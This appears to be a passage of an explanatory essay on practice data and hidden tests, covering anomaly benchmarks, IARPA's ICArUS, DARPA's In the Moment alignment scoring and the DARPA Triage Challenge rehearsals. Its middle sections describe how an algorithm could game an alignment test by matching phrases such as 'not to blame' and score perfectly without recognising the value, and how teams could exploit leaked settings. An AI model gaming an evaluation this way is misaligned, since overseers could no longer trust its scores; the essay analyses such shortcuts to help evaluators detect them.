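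Wu and Keogh also showed that a program may need very little information to find anomalies. They searched for one-line formulas that would separate the anomalies from the rest of the data in 367 series published by Yahoo, and succeeded with 316. For 193 of those, they had to choose only one number per series. They chose it using the answers, which teams don't have for a hidden test. But a team could choose the number using practice answers and apply it to the test if the evaluator left the relevant setting unchanged.

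Researchers have been slow to abandon such datasets. *PaAno* (2026) still lists anomalies that appear only at the end of a series as one flaw of commonly used benchmarks, and uses a newer collection with more realistic assumptions.

### Unequal knowledge among teams

If an evaluator gives each of twelve teams a different set of 20 scenarios, about eight teams will see the type that makes up 5% of scenarios, and the other four may lose points on the test through bad luck. If all the teams receive the same 20 scenarios, they have the same information, but there is a 36% chance that none of them sees the type. The evaluator could add an example by hand, but should then tell teams that the practice set no longer shows the true frequencies.

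Separate sets also reveal more in total than a shared set, because teams can pool them. Pooling adds nothing when everyone has the same 20 scenarios, but twelve teams with separate sets would have 240 between them. The chance of seeing a type with a frequency of 1% would rise from 18% to 91%, and the teams would know nearly all the templates. Rivals may not want to share, but an organisation that enters two teams can easily do so, and so can people who change jobs.

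Returning teams have a similar advantage. A team that has kept 20 practice scenarios from each of three annual rounds has 60. If the generator has stayed the same, the team has a 95% chance of having seen the 5% type, compared with 64% for a newcomer. The team may also remember what went wrong in earlier tests. A newcomer to GNOME's evaluations would likewise have needed all the previously released changes to catch up. An evaluator can keep an archive for newcomers with very little effort, but it can't give them the experience of building and repairing a system for three years.

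### When the practice scenarios are different

With shifted practice, the formulas still work, but they describe the practice generator. A team can learn only the test settings that the evaluator left unchanged, and it can't know which those are. In the triage example, a team that practises on collapsed buildings might correctly infer that an ambulance arrives between minute 20 and minute 30, but it learns nothing from this about the helicopter in the bombing test. If the evaluator has reused the part of the program that sets the number of casualties, the team's estimate of three to eight will still be right.

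A team that mistakes shifted practice for the real distribution can do worse than if it had not practised. Software that prepares nobody for transport until minute 19 will miss every helicopter in the test, since the last one lands at minute 15. More practice makes this mistake worse, because with 240 scenarios the team would know the ambulance's window to within a few seconds and have even less reason to doubt it.

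Software that learns from examples can pick up the false conclusion in training, without anyone drawing it deliberately. The 2018 paper *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* tested this with CoinRun, a game whose levels come from a generator. It reports that agents became too specialised to their training levels, even without a deliberate shift between training and test, and that they needed far more levels to generalise well than earlier researchers had used. Training scores may not reveal this problem. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents that had all earned the best possible reward in training could still differ drastically in their test performance.

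Schematic stand-ins reveal no true frequencies or ranges because their values are made up, but a team may still mistake those values for real ones. If "vehicle 1" arrives at minute one in every stand-in, a learning system trained on them will learn to predict that arrival time. Stand-ins can also reveal categories more reliably than real scenarios do. If the file format lists "burn" as a permitted value of "injury", every team knows about burns before running anything. With 20 real scenarios, only 64% of teams would see an injury type that occurs in 5% of scenarios.

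Organizers would prevent many false inferences by telling teams, "Transport times and injury rates in these scenarios differ from those in the test. The file format and scoring are the same." MUC-7's teams never received a warning of this kind.

### Publishing the settings, as in ICArUS

The simplest way to deal with unequal knowledge is to publish the settings. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, gave the teams many of the settings in ICArUS, an IARPA programme that ran from 2010 to 2014. The teams built computer models of how the brain makes sense of sparse and ambiguous evidence, as intelligence analysts have to do. Three teams took part in the first phase and two in the second (Burns, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2014, *Integrated Cognitive-neuroscience Architectures for Understanding Sensemaking (ICArUS)*). Both second-phase teams had taken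 part in the first, so there were no newcomers who could be at a disadvantage.

In the second phase, a model played "Blue", which defended places on a map against a computer-controlled attacker called "Red". On each trial, the model estimated the probability of an attack and, in most missions, chose whether to move its forces away. Red was generally more likely to attack where Blue was weak and where there was more to destroy.

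Bonaceto and Fine (2014), in a guide for software developers with the same main title, gave the exact probabilities. A "passive" Red had a 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% chance of attacking, depending on the place, and an "aggressive" Red had a 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% chance. The guide also gave the reliability of the intercepted signals, which indicated activity 60% of the time when Red was going to attack and 20% of the time when it was not. It listed the trials on which a model could review past attacks and included a sample exam.

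Teams would have struggled to infer these numbers. With 20 practice trials spread evenly over the four kinds of place, a team would have had only five for each, so its estimate of a 40% attack probability would have had a margin of error of about 43 points.

MITRE did keep one important setting secret, the trial on which Red changed its style in two of the five missions. In the test specification, Burns (2014) named the possible styles but not when the change happened, so a model had to infer the timing from the attacks. In one mission, if the four kinds of place are equally common, a passive Red attacks on 35% of trials and an aggressive Red on 65%. Starting from even odds, six attacks in ten trials make an aggressive Red about 78% likely. The other mission was harder because both styles attacked about half the time overall. A model had to look at where the attacks happened to tell whether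 Red was paying attention to Blue's weakness or to the value of the target.

This much disclosure did little harm in ICArUS, because MITRE gave human players the same probability tables and scored the models on how closely they matched the humans. For the change of style, Burns counted how many trials people took to give the new style a probability above 50%, and compared this with the model's number:

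score = 1 − |human trials − model trials| / human trials, with a minimum of 0

If people took eight trials, a model that took six would score 75%, and one that switched immediately would score zero. So a team that had learned when the change would happen could not have gained by reacting faster than people do.

But it could have gained by copying their delay. MITRE gave the teams human responses from pilot exams to help them develop their models. One of the two pilot exams in this phase left out the missions with a change, so the teams had very few examples. A single example can't show how wide a range is, but it would be enough if the evaluator reused the same trial in the final exam. An evaluator who wants to keep such a moment hidden should draw a new one for the test.

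A triage evaluator has to be more selective than MITRE about what it publishes. It could publish the rate of internal bleeding if that rate is realistic. But if it published the helicopter's exact window, every team could exploit it, and their scores would all be too high even though the teams were equally well informed.

For anomaly detection, Wu and Keogh suggest putting exactly one anomaly in each test series and telling everyone so. The program then only has to locate the anomaly, which makes scoring simple and the scores easier to interpret. *PaAno* treats a limit of one anomaly per series as unrealistic, and the rule does remove the need to detect whether anything is wrong at all, an ability that matters a great deal to someone watching a real sensor. Wu and Keogh accept that evaluators should test that ability separately.

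### Changing the settings, reserving categories or limiting practice

An evaluator who doesn't want to publish a setting can widen its range. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues recommend generators that deliberately vary whatever the software should be able to handle, in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*. If the helicopter can land at any time from minute 3 to minute 40 in both practice and the test, teams have much less to exploit and their practice scores still predict their test scores. But the test is less focused, so the evaluator needs more scenarios to measure performance at any particular landing time. Some scenes may also be unrealistic.

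An evaluator can change a setting for the test and still keep each scene realistic, for example by using a window of 10 to 15 minutes in practice and 18 to 23 in the test. But this turns same-generator practice into shifted practice, so practice scores predict test scores less reliably, and teams that were not told about the change may prepare for the wrong window.

When a test hides the moment of a change, the range of possible times needs a special kind of widening. If the sensor fault has a 3% chance of starting in each minute, as long as it has not already started, the software cannot use the elapsed time to predict whether the fault is about to begin. Software that always signalled at minute 30 would be right in 60% of runs. About 16% of the hour-long runs would have no fault at all, which would expose programs that signal at a fixed time. The scoring would still have to penalise delay,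 because software that always signalled at the end would be right in 84% of runs, but about 38 minutes late on average in those runs.

This design also produces less useful data per run, because in 14% of runs the fault starts within the first five minutes, leaving little time to measure how the software performs normally. That is a good reason for evaluators to prefer a narrow range. They could compromise by guaranteeing a normal period of known length and applying the constant chance only after it.

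*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that common ways of adding randomness do not necessarily prevent or detect overfitting. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues propose basing evaluations on many environments sampled from a distribution, which makes it harder to do well by tuning to one of them.

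Reserving categories gives stronger protection against pooling. Suppose the evaluator keeps 10 of its 30 templates for the test. A team with 20 practice scenarios will see about 13 templates instead of 15, so the reservation hardly matters to a single team. But twelve such teams that pool their 240 scenarios will know at most 20 templates instead of nearly all 30. However, practice scores no longer predict the overall result, and teams may fairly complain if a reserved template requires something that nobody mentioned. The evaluator also needs new reserved templates for the next round, because returning teams may know the old ones.

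Limiting practice is easy, but it takes away more of what teams legitimately need than of what they could exploit. With five scenarios instead of 20, a team with a true success rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 35 points on its practice score, so it would hardly know whether its system worked. But the earliest and latest landing times it saw would still be, on average, within 50 seconds of the ends of the helicopter's window.

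## Practice for tests of whether decisions match a person's values

In the triage example, the software scores points for doing what a panel of experienced medics would have done. That works only when the medics mostly agree. DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with decisions on which medics often disagree, such as whether to treat a wounded attacker before a less badly wounded victim. These decisions have no right answer to score against, so the programme measures whether an algorithm decides as particular trusted people would.

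Practice scenarios for such a test can reveal how the writers put a value such as loyalty or merit into words, as well as frequencies and ranges. A team can tune its software to that wording, and the software may then pass the test without being able to recognise the value anywhere else.

### Probes, attributes and alignment scores

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that Matt Turek, manager of the In the Moment programme, borrowed the idea from medical imaging. Radiologists may disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers check whether a computer's outline falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. The programme compares decisions in a similar way.

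A *probe* is a question that an evaluator asks a person or an algorithm within a scenario. Most are forced-choice, meaning they offer a few options. A *decision-maker attribute* is a tendency that shows in the answers, such as risk aversion. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduced 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes. In one, an ambulance worker is loading a wounded man when the police identify him as an armed robber. The shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition, and the ambulance has room for one. Taking the robber counts as high "continuing care", the tendency to stay with a current patient, and unloading him to take the clerk counts as low.

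The *alignment target* is the set of attribute values that the algorithm should match, and the *alignment score* measures how closely it matches them, usually from 0 to 1. DARPA let the teams choose the formula. In a simple version, a person's value for an attribute is the share of probes on which they pick the "high" option. If a medic stays with the current patient in eight of ten probes and an algorithm does so in six, the alignment score is 1 − |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.8.

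A real score has to combine several attributes, and for Phase 1 DARPA wanted algorithms to match a group of trusted people, which it expected to number only three to five. Their answers would form a distribution, and the algorithm's answers had to fall within the largest cluster. *An Approach for Visualizing Comparison of Human and AI Decision-Making*, by Phillips, Tanaka and Woods, describes a technique for reducing experts' triage decisions to a few dimensions so that people and algorithms can be compared.

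According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology (SoarTech) identify and measure the attributes, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the algorithms, and CACI runs the evaluation. Under DARPA's plan, Raytheon BBN and SoarTech also write scenarios and probes and supply the alignment scores. DARPA barred the evaluator from holding either of the other two kinds of contract.

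### A practice session and a test session

In a practice session under DARPA's 2022 plan, BBN or SoarTech writes a scenario and puts its probes to people with triage experience, whose answers provide a target. The algorithm receives the scenario as structured data, so it doesn't have to interpret pictures or sound. It answers the same probes, and the scoring software converts its answers into attribute values and an alignment score.

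DARPA also wanted Kitware and Parallax to have the scoring software, so they could explore how different probes affected the attribute values and the score. A team with this access hardly needs an answer key, because it can choose each option in turn and see which one raises the value for continuing care. This openness is reasonable, because a team can't build an algorithm that shows an attribute without knowing what the programme means by it.

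In a test session, CACI supplies a new target and the probes that produced it. The team adjusts its algorithm to the target, and CACI checks whether the algorithm's answers fall in the right region. DARPA suggested checking this with a hold-out set of probes that had elicited the same attributes from the trusted people. The plan allowed new probes from CACI, BBN and SoarTech, so the held-out probes could come from the same writers as the practice probes or from different ones. If BBN's writers produced both sets, a team that had learned their habits in practice could use that knowledge in the test.

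Under the plan, triage professionals also compare decisions from the aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm that ignores the attributes, and a human, without knowing which is which. They then choose a decision-maker to delegate to. DARPA's goal for Phase 1 was for them to prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline 60% of the time.

### The dry run and the Phase 1 results

The plan sets a date for the dry run but leaves its scenarios to CACI. Neither Kitware's accounts of Phase 1 nor the evaluation team's slides describe what the dry run contained, how it differed from the Phase 1 evaluation or what CACI changed in between. These details can't be inferred from the plan, because the programme departed from it in other ways. DARPA had intended Phase 2 to cover mass-casualty triage, but Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the phase, which began in April 2025, also covered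 cybersecurity.

Kitware's account of the Phase 1 results gives no numbers either. The company reports that its algorithms matched people on several attributes, did better than baseline models and earned higher trust ratings, but doesn't say by how much or how many people took part. The delegation figures in Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), "from 60% in Phase 1 to 85%", are DARPA's goals for the two phases, not results.

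The best available figures probably come from Phase 2, since they include tests on several attributes at once. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, present them in undated slides. They recruited 75 military participants, mostly combat medics, and report results for 64. Participants first answered probes on four attributes:

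- merit focus, or how much a patient's moral responsibility for the situation matters
- affiliation focus, or how far they favour patients from their own unit
- personal safety, or how much they protect themselves in danger
- search or stay, or whether they look for more casualties or keep treating the ones they have

The evaluators then showed each participant decisions from an algorithm set to a target close to the participant's own values, from the same kind of algorithm set to a distant target, and from a baseline. Participants rated how much they trusted each of the three. When the target combined several attributes, participants chose the algorithm with the close target over the baseline in 85% of forced choices.

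Alignment predicted trust much less well. The correlation was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. Both results can hold because someone can prefer one algorithm to another without trusting either very much. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) found an effect in the same direction among 263 civilians without medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI's decisions matched the participant's own.

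These studies support the programme's basic idea that people prefer to delegate to something that decides as they do. They don't show why an algorithm chose as it did. If the algorithm picked a participant's preferred option because it recognised a phrase, and the participant saw only the decision, they would have no reason to trust it less.

### What teams learn from the wording

Some of what a team learns from the wording is legitimate. One of Hu and colleagues' probes is set in a field hospital, where a doctor and an inexperienced assistant have six casualties to treat. They can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance of survival, or they can split up, giving the doctor's three patients a high chance and the assistant's three a low one. It isn't obvious which choice is more averse to risk.

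Hu and colleagues label the split as high risk aversion. They define risk aversion by how much the outcome can vary, so the label fits if the outcome is the number of survivors. Suppose treating everyone together gives each of the six patients a 50% chance of survival, while splitting up gives three of them a 90% chance and the other three a 10% chance, and that each patient's survival is independent. Both plans save three people on average, but the standard deviation is about 1.2 survivors for treating everyone together (√(6 × 0.5 × 0.5)) and about 0.7 for splitting up (√(6 × 0.9 × 0.1)). Yet a cautious doctor might well think that leaving three people with a 10% chance was the bigger risk. A team needs an example like this to know what the programme counts as risk aversion.

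But practice can also teach a team shortcuts. Suppose it sees this probe about merit focus:

> Two soldiers have equally serious leg wounds. Do you treat (A) the soldier who ignored an order and set off the mine, or (B) the soldier who was not to blame?

Option B counts as high merit focus. The hidden test has a probe by the same writer:

> Two sailors have equally serious burns. Do you treat (A) the sailor who was not to blame, or (B) the sailor who left the fuel valve open?

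A program could look for the words "not to blame", pick that option when the target is high merit focus, and pick the other when the target is low. It would answer both probes correctly for a medic who always favours the blameless patient and for one who never does. The simple formula would give it an alignment score of 1 in all these cases. Comparing it with a baseline would only make it look better, since a baseline that ignores merit might choose either option.

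If the writer instead described the first sailor as the one "who tried to shut the fuel valve", the program would find no matching phrase and would have to guess. For a medic who always favours the blameless patient, its expected alignment score over many such probes would be about 0.5. If option B were the sailor "who insists he was not to blame, although the log shows that he opened the valve", the program would wrongly pick him, and it would score 0 on a test made up of such probes.

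*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kitware method that could learn this rule from examples, without any team writing it on purpose. For each new scenario, the method finds the five training scenarios with the most similar text, while making sure that they include every possible score for the attribute. A language model reads these examples, with their scores and written reasons, and then scores each new option. A simple calculation picks the option whose scores are closest to the target. If the target is 0.9 for merit and 0.2 for affiliation, an option that scores 1.0 and 0.1 is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14, from the target, so it is picked over one that scores 0.2 and 0.6, which is √(0.7² + 0.4²), or 0.81, away.

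When this method is used on the scenario about the sailors, its five examples may well include the one about the soldiers, with a top score beside "not to blame". The language model could then reach the right answer either by working out who caused the fire or by giving the same score to the same words.

Kitware used domain-specific examples in Phase 1 but doesn't explain in its account whether they came from practice probes. Adams and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets about other subjects, one of them built from questions on the forum AskReddit. They kept the training and test scenarios separate, which prevents the method from retrieving a test scenario along with its answers. Phrases can still recur across the two sets.

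Some evidence suggests that language models can do without practice probes. Hu and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B only a definition of each attribute and a description of its high and low levels. With no target, the model chose the "high" option about half the time. With the definitions, it chose correctly about 80% of the time for high targets and 76% for low ones. Sampling its answers repeatedly under both the high and the low instructions raised these figures to 83% and 86%.

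This result doesn't rule out phrase matching, though, because the scenario writers meant the labels to be obvious from the definitions. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example from the same six attributes, in which a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. A model with a high target for "moral desert" treated the less injured person first, citing that person's greater "moral merit", a phrase that also appears in Hu and colleagues' definition. The model still had to connect trying to stop a thief with merit, so it probably did more than match words. But its explanation is poor evidence of how it chose, because it could have taken the phrase from its instructions.

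Shortcuts can raise a team's score more when an attribute has few probes. Hu and colleagues have 21 scenarios for utilitarianism but only three for "protocol focus", the tendency to stick to the rules. They give each attribute equal weight, so one protocol probe is worth 5.6 percentage points of the overall score, compared with 0.8 for a utilitarianism probe. A team that learned how one writer phrased the three protocol probes could gain up to 17 points.

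### New settings, new kinds of probe or new people

An evaluator who suspects that teams have tuned to the wording can change where the scenario takes place, how the probes express an attribute, or whose values the algorithm has to match. The table shows how each change would affect the phrase-matching program.

| Change in the hidden test | Program that matches "not to blame" | What the change tests |
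|---|---|---|
| New setting, old kind of probe | Still scores 1 | Whether the algorithm copes with new places, equipment and injuries |
| New kind of probe | Falls to about 0.5, or to 0 if the wording misleads it | Whether it recognises the attribute in another form |
| New target person, old kind of probe | Still scores 1 if the person always or never favours the blameless | Whether it can adjust to different values |

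The setting is the easiest thing to change. In a few minutes, a writer can move the two soldiers in the example above to a submarine, and the scenario will look very different. But the link between the attribute and the answer options stays the same, so the change would expose an algorithm that had learned to rely on helicopters but not one that had learned to identify blame by a particular phrase.

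New kinds of probe can directly address the problem of wording that gives away the answer. The writer can describe what each patient did without judging it, or put the tell-tale phrase in the wrong option. The evaluator can also ask for open-ended answers, which DARPA wanted algorithms to be able to give by the end of Phase 2. Using different writers also helps, since people tend not to notice their own habits.

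A new probe may measure a different attribute from the old ones. For example, a medic may favour the blameless sailor, who tried to shut the valve, because he seems more useful in an emergency rather than because he is blameless. In the Moment can check for this more easily than most evaluations, because trusted people answer the same probes as the algorithm. Suppose a medic's merit focus is 0.8 on both the old and new probes, while the algorithm's falls from 0.8 to 0.55. The algorithm has probably learned the old wording. If the medic's value also falls to 0.55, the new probes are measuring something else. DARPA suggests held-out probes that draw the same attributes from the trusted people, which builds in this check.

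A test of whether decisions match a person's values needs a fair number of probes, because a measurement based on 20 probes is as imprecise as a practice score based on 20 scenarios. DARPA wanted no more than hundreds of questions in total for each domain, presumably because busy medics had to answer them. Those questions are split across several attributes and two kinds of probe, which leaves few for each comparison. Pooling the answers of several medics makes the human figures more precise, but the precision of the algorithm's figure still depends on the number of probes.

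McVay and colleagues used virtual reality to test whether people's answers to written probes predicted how they behaved in a more realistic emergency, and report effects on the order of treatment, evacuation decisions and tagging. This suggests that the probes measure something real about people, but they may not measure the same thing in an algorithm. A medic who favours blameless patients in written answers probably has a general preference, while a program that does so may only have a rule about sentences. To find out, the evaluator would have to run the program in the realistic emergency as well.

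Choosing a new target person is of limited help, because in Adams and colleagues' method the language model scores the options without knowing the target, and the team can reuse those scores for any target. One of their datasets has six attributes with seven possible levels each, or 7⁶ = 117,649 possible targets, and switching between them changes only the final calculation. If the model has been scoring particular phrases in the options, the same phrases will work for every new target.

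New people help more when their values depend on the situation. DARPA wanted algorithms to show an attribute in the same contexts as the trusted person, not just at the same average level. For example, a medic might favour the blameless patient whenever the injuries are about equal, which happens in 70% of probes, and otherwise treat the more badly injured patient, who in these probes is always the one to blame. A program that picks the blameless patient in a random 70% of probes would have the same merit focus as the medic, 0.7, and the simple formula would give it an alignment score of 1. But it would agree with the medic on only 58% of probes (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An evaluator who brings in new people should therefore compare individual decisions as well as averages.

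In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used In the Moment's methods with new participants at two military sites. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* gives no results, but it lists merit focus, affiliation focus, and patients' potential quality and quantity of life among the factors in the trial. The last two were not among McVay and colleagues' four attributes. If alignment scores turned out lower than in the American study, the difference could come from the people, the attributes or the scenarios. Reporting merit and affiliation separately would at least remove the difference in attributes.

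Before adopting any of these changes, an evaluator can easily check whether the hidden probes reward phrase matching. DARPA suggested testing the alignment score with scripted decisions and simple rule-based algorithms. The evaluator could build such an algorithm that searches only the answer options for phrases from the practice probes. If it scores 0.9 on the hidden test, the writers should revise the hidden probes before the teams' algorithms run on them.

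Teams still need to know what the attributes mean. An evaluator can publish the definitions and a few labelled probes for each attribute, especially for disputed cases like the field hospital, and have different writers produce most of the hidden test. Those writers should work from the same definitions, and the writers of the practice probes should label some of the new probes without seeing the intended answers. If the two groups disagree about which option is risk-averse, a team could lose points for applying what it learned from the practice probes.

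## Full rehearsals before a scored competition

The plan for In the Moment sets a date for the dry run but gives few details of its contents. DARPA has published much more about practice for another medical competition, the DARPA Triage Challenge, which ended in November 2026. Some teams built drones and ground robots to search for casualties. Others, in a data competition, wrote programs to predict which life-saving treatments a trauma patient will need. In each of the challenge's three years, DARPA held a practice event, called a workshop, some months before the scored event.

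In the data competition, a workshop came close to a full rehearsal. DARPA's *Data Competition Rules Challenge Event 3* (2025) explains that teams submit preliminary programs, DARPA runs them on patients the teams have not seen, and the teams receive the results, which do not count officially.

### How the test software talks to a team's program

In the evaluation system at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a message queue called RabbitMQ carries the hidden patients' data from the test software to each team's container and brings the predictions back.

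Version 4 of DARPA's *Interface Control Document Phase 3 Data Competition* (2025) describes how the test software and the container exchange data. In a task called Continuous Alert, the test software sends one patient's data in 30-second segments. After each segment, the container returns five confidence scores between 0 and 1, one for each kind of treatment the patient might receive in the next 15 minutes. If the answer takes more than 30 seconds or misspells a treatment's name, the test software skips the rest of that patient's data and moves to the next patient. When a patient's data ends, the test software sends a "cleanup" message so that the container can clear its memory.

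In First Look, one of the two other tasks, the program receives data from the first five minutes of prehospital care and must predict which treatments the patient will receive, and when, up to four hours after admission. In Resource Allocation, it must divide a limited supply of beds, blood, ventilators, operations and evacuation places among a group of patients.

### The same form with different patients

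DARPA promises training data "in the same form as data will appear during the evaluation". The full training records include information that a medic could not have known at the time, such as how the patient fared, and DARPA removes it from the test. A program that relied on this information would perform very well in a team's own trials but would not have it in the test. Training data in the test's form lets the team discover this problem early.

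DARPA's promise covers only the format. The test patients do come from the same collection as the training patients, drawn from two hospital systems, so this is also same-generator practice. But DARPA could have kept its promise while taking the test patients from a third hospital, with older people and more gunshot wounds. A program might then read every message correctly but predict badly. DARPA also reserved the right to degrade or remove a sensor's readings. That would change the content of the messages but not their format, since any field can already be empty.

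### Faults that need a full-length run

DARPA planned to give teams copies of the test software and the message queue, along with an automatic check that runs a team's code on a small set of patients. These serve as a smoke test, but they can easily miss faults that depend on how long the test lasts.

Speed is one example. For the final, DARPA set a limit of ten patients an hour in Continuous Alert, an average of six minutes each. A patient with four hours of data has 480 segments, which leaves 0.75 seconds per segment. A program that takes five seconds per segment always meets the 30-second limit but needs 40 minutes for that patient.

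Rare stalls are harder to predict. Suppose a program has a 0.1% chance of taking more than 30 seconds to process any one segment. It has a 94% chance of processing a practice patient's half-hour of data without stalling (0.999^60), but a 62% chance with four hours of data (0.999^480). In the final, it would lose part of the record in more than a third of the longest cases, however good its predictions were.

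A program that ignores the cleanup message may also run well at first. If it keeps 300 megabytes from each patient, it will fill the test machine's 64 gigabytes after about 210 patients. If it instead mixes one patient's pulse into the next patient's record, it won't crash, and the team will see only a disappointing score.

Teams can look for many of these faults themselves, at little cost. DARPA names the type of Amazon computer it rents for the evaluation, and teams can rent the same type for $1.505 an hour. A run of 240 patients at the limit of ten an hour would cost about $36. However, teams must pay for both rehearsals and training from a fixed computing allowance. Six of the most expensive machines on DARPA's list would cost about $14,800 for a week, so a team that spends its whole allowance on training may be unable to afford a rehearsal.

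### From the first workshop to the final

DARPA split the last workshop in two. The dates below come from its schedule for 2026.

| Date | Event | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Workshop 3, part 1 | First Look and Continuous Alert, no time limit |
| 15 June | Workshop 3, part 2 | All three tasks, new scoring |
| 28 June to 30 July | Qualification for the final | One successful scored run |
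| 30 September | Final submission | All three tasks, time limits |
| 13 November | Awards | |

DARPA's *Qualification Guide Workshop 3* (2026) admitted to the workshop every data team that had qualified for the year, and strongly encouraged teams to test their connection to the scoring system beforehand. For the final, DARPA's *Qualification Guide Finals* (2026) required each team to get its program through the scoring system successfully, but set no minimum score. That is a sensible rule for an integration test because it excludes programs that don't work without excluding those that predict badly.

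Teams had 15 weeks between part 2 and the final deadline, compared with about six weeks between the dry-run report and the final test in the plan for In the Moment, so they had time for substantial repairs. But they had only one workshop in which to practise Resource Allocation. DARPA published the final's time limits after part 2, so teams had to check their speed against them later, on their own machines or in the qualification run.

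### What changed in the interface

In version 3 of the *Interface Control Document*, DARPA had left the time limits blank and promised them after part 2. Version 4 supplied them. (Its cover says July 2025, almost certainly a slip for 2026.)

Version 4 also dropped two fields, "severe hemorrhage" and "respiratory distress", from the casualty report, a simulated version of what a drone or robot might observe about a patient. DARPA doesn't explain why. A program that had relied on the hemorrhage field to predict blood transfusions would still run, because all the fields were optional, but it would predict less well. If the June workshop included the field, that program's score there would have overstated how well it would do without it. To find out by how much, the team would have to remove the field from its training data and measure the difference.

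Version 4 also corrected two of the commands for starting a program, which version 3 had printed with one dash instead of two. It explained that giving a patient an empty list of resources means the same as leaving the patient out. People tend to ask about such details once they start writing real programs, though DARPA doesn't say what prompted the change.

Some mistakes remained in version 4. One example message requests five predictions per treatment, one for each 15-minute block, but by the document's own definition, the times in that message require 17. A reply of the wrong length is invalid, so a team that had built its program around the example could have submitted invalid replies for every patient. In the instructions for "Workshop 3", the tag that teams must put on their code ends in "challenge", where version 3 had used "workshop". The tag determines which version of the code DARPA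 runs, so using the wrong one can spoil an entry even if the program itself is unchanged. A team would notice either problem the first time it went through the real procedure.

A rehearsal is less likely to expose a mistake that produces valid answers. DARPA's *Predicting the Future of Trauma Care*, a web page about the final, describes Continuous Alert as predicting treatments in the next 20 minutes, but the rules and the interface document give 15 minutes. A team that followed the web page would get a slightly lower score but no error message, and would probably blame its model.

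### Rehearsing the scoring

The workshops were also a rehearsal for DARPA, which had not finished its scoring rules when it planned part 1. In First Look, each program does three runs with different input data. For part 1, half of each run's score was for predicting which treatments a patient would receive, and half was for predicting when. DARPA planned to decide after part 1 what minimum standard each run had to meet and how far off a predicted time could be.

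The second decision can change a score a lot. A program ranks the 15-minute blocks by how likely each is to contain the treatment, and earns 1 divided by the rank of the correct block. If it ranks the correct block third and the block just before it in time first, it earns 1/3. If DARPA also accepts the neighbouring blocks, because hospital staff don't always record times exactly, the same answer earns 1. If the rule changed after March, a team that compared its March score with a later one might mistake the effect of the new rule for an improvement in its program.

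A good program could fail the minimum standard. Each program returns detailed predictions and one number for the chance that the patient will receive any of the treatments. DARPA uses this number only to check the minimum standard, and a run that falls short scores zero. A team might reasonably concentrate on the detailed predictions and return 0.5 for every patient. This would not have lowered its score in part 1, where the standard did not yet apply. In the final, a constant answer would probably fall short in all three runs, and the team's whole First Look score would be zero.

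Something similar may have happened in 2025. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* lists the scores of nine data teams, each of which did three runs with different input data. Two teams, AID3D and Deep Breathe, scored exactly 16.67 in every run. Two working programs are very unlikely to match to two decimal places in all three runs. More likely, both gave the same fixed answer for every patient, or the test software filled one in for them. They still finished ahead of two teams whose scores varied. Anyone who saw three identical scores in a workshop would have suspected a fault, but DARPA required only the teams it funded to attend, and these two were self-funded.

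Organisers can also make arithmetic errors. In the 2024 robot competition, a team's final score was the average of its two best runs, according to DARPA's *Advancing the Future of Triage*. The published table shows runs of 0, 56 and 0 for the team PRONTO. Its two best average 28, but its listed score is 30.5, so either a run score or the total is wrong. The error doesn't affect PRONTO's place, though it could have in a closer contest. Organisers could catch such errors before the scored competition by recalculating every total from a rehearsal's raw results.

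### Robots, operators and a crowded course

Robots and their operators can fail in more ways than a program in a container, and a video filmed at home shows few of them. To qualify for the 2026 robot final, teams had to film each type of vehicle covering at least 15 metres. DARPA didn't ask them to show several vehicles of the same type at once, although it had permission to fly ten drones simultaneously at its events. A video of one drone can't show whether ten would overload a radio link, or whether an operator who can manage three would lose track of seven.

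DARPA gave operators an open-book exam on the rules and the interface, which they could retake until they scored 90%. It also required each team to be able to stop every vehicle in radio range within 60 seconds. An operator who knows that rule may still press the wrong button in the dark, with smoke on the course and actors calling for help. Teams whose robots had navigated successfully at the spring workshop could reuse their accepted videos of driving, emergency stops and night operation unless they had changed the equipment, which suggests that DARPA trusted performance on a course more than videos.

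The 2024 results show why a failed run is hard to interpret. Of the 33 runs by 11 robot teams, 13 scored zero. Five teams scored zero twice and more than zero once. One of them, PRONTO, came fourth of nine a year later, with points on both courses. DARPA doesn't explain the zeros. A team might have found no casualties, which would give a buyer reason to doubt the technology, or its robots might never have left the start, perhaps because of a loose cable.

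A rehearsal on a physical course can use a different scenario from the scored one. DARPA's practice event in March 2025 included a rocket-attack course in Perry, Georgia. The competition that September was also in Perry, but the scored courses were a C-130 aircraft and a night course. Teams could get used to the site, the equipment and the staff without necessarily learning where the casualties would lie. For the 2026 final, DARPA moved to Disaster City, a training site in Texas, so even teams that knew Perry well had to adapt.

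Teams can organise rehearsals too. The robot competition's winner, RoboScout from the University of Maryland, held several test events with a US Air Force training centre, including a simulated mass-casualty incident at a rescue training site in Virginia. *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…* (Herschbach, 2026) reports that team leader Derek Paley credited the win partly to this culture of field testing. His explanation is plausible, but winners can usually offer a plausible explanation, and losing teams may have tested just as much.

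### Did earlier results predict the final?

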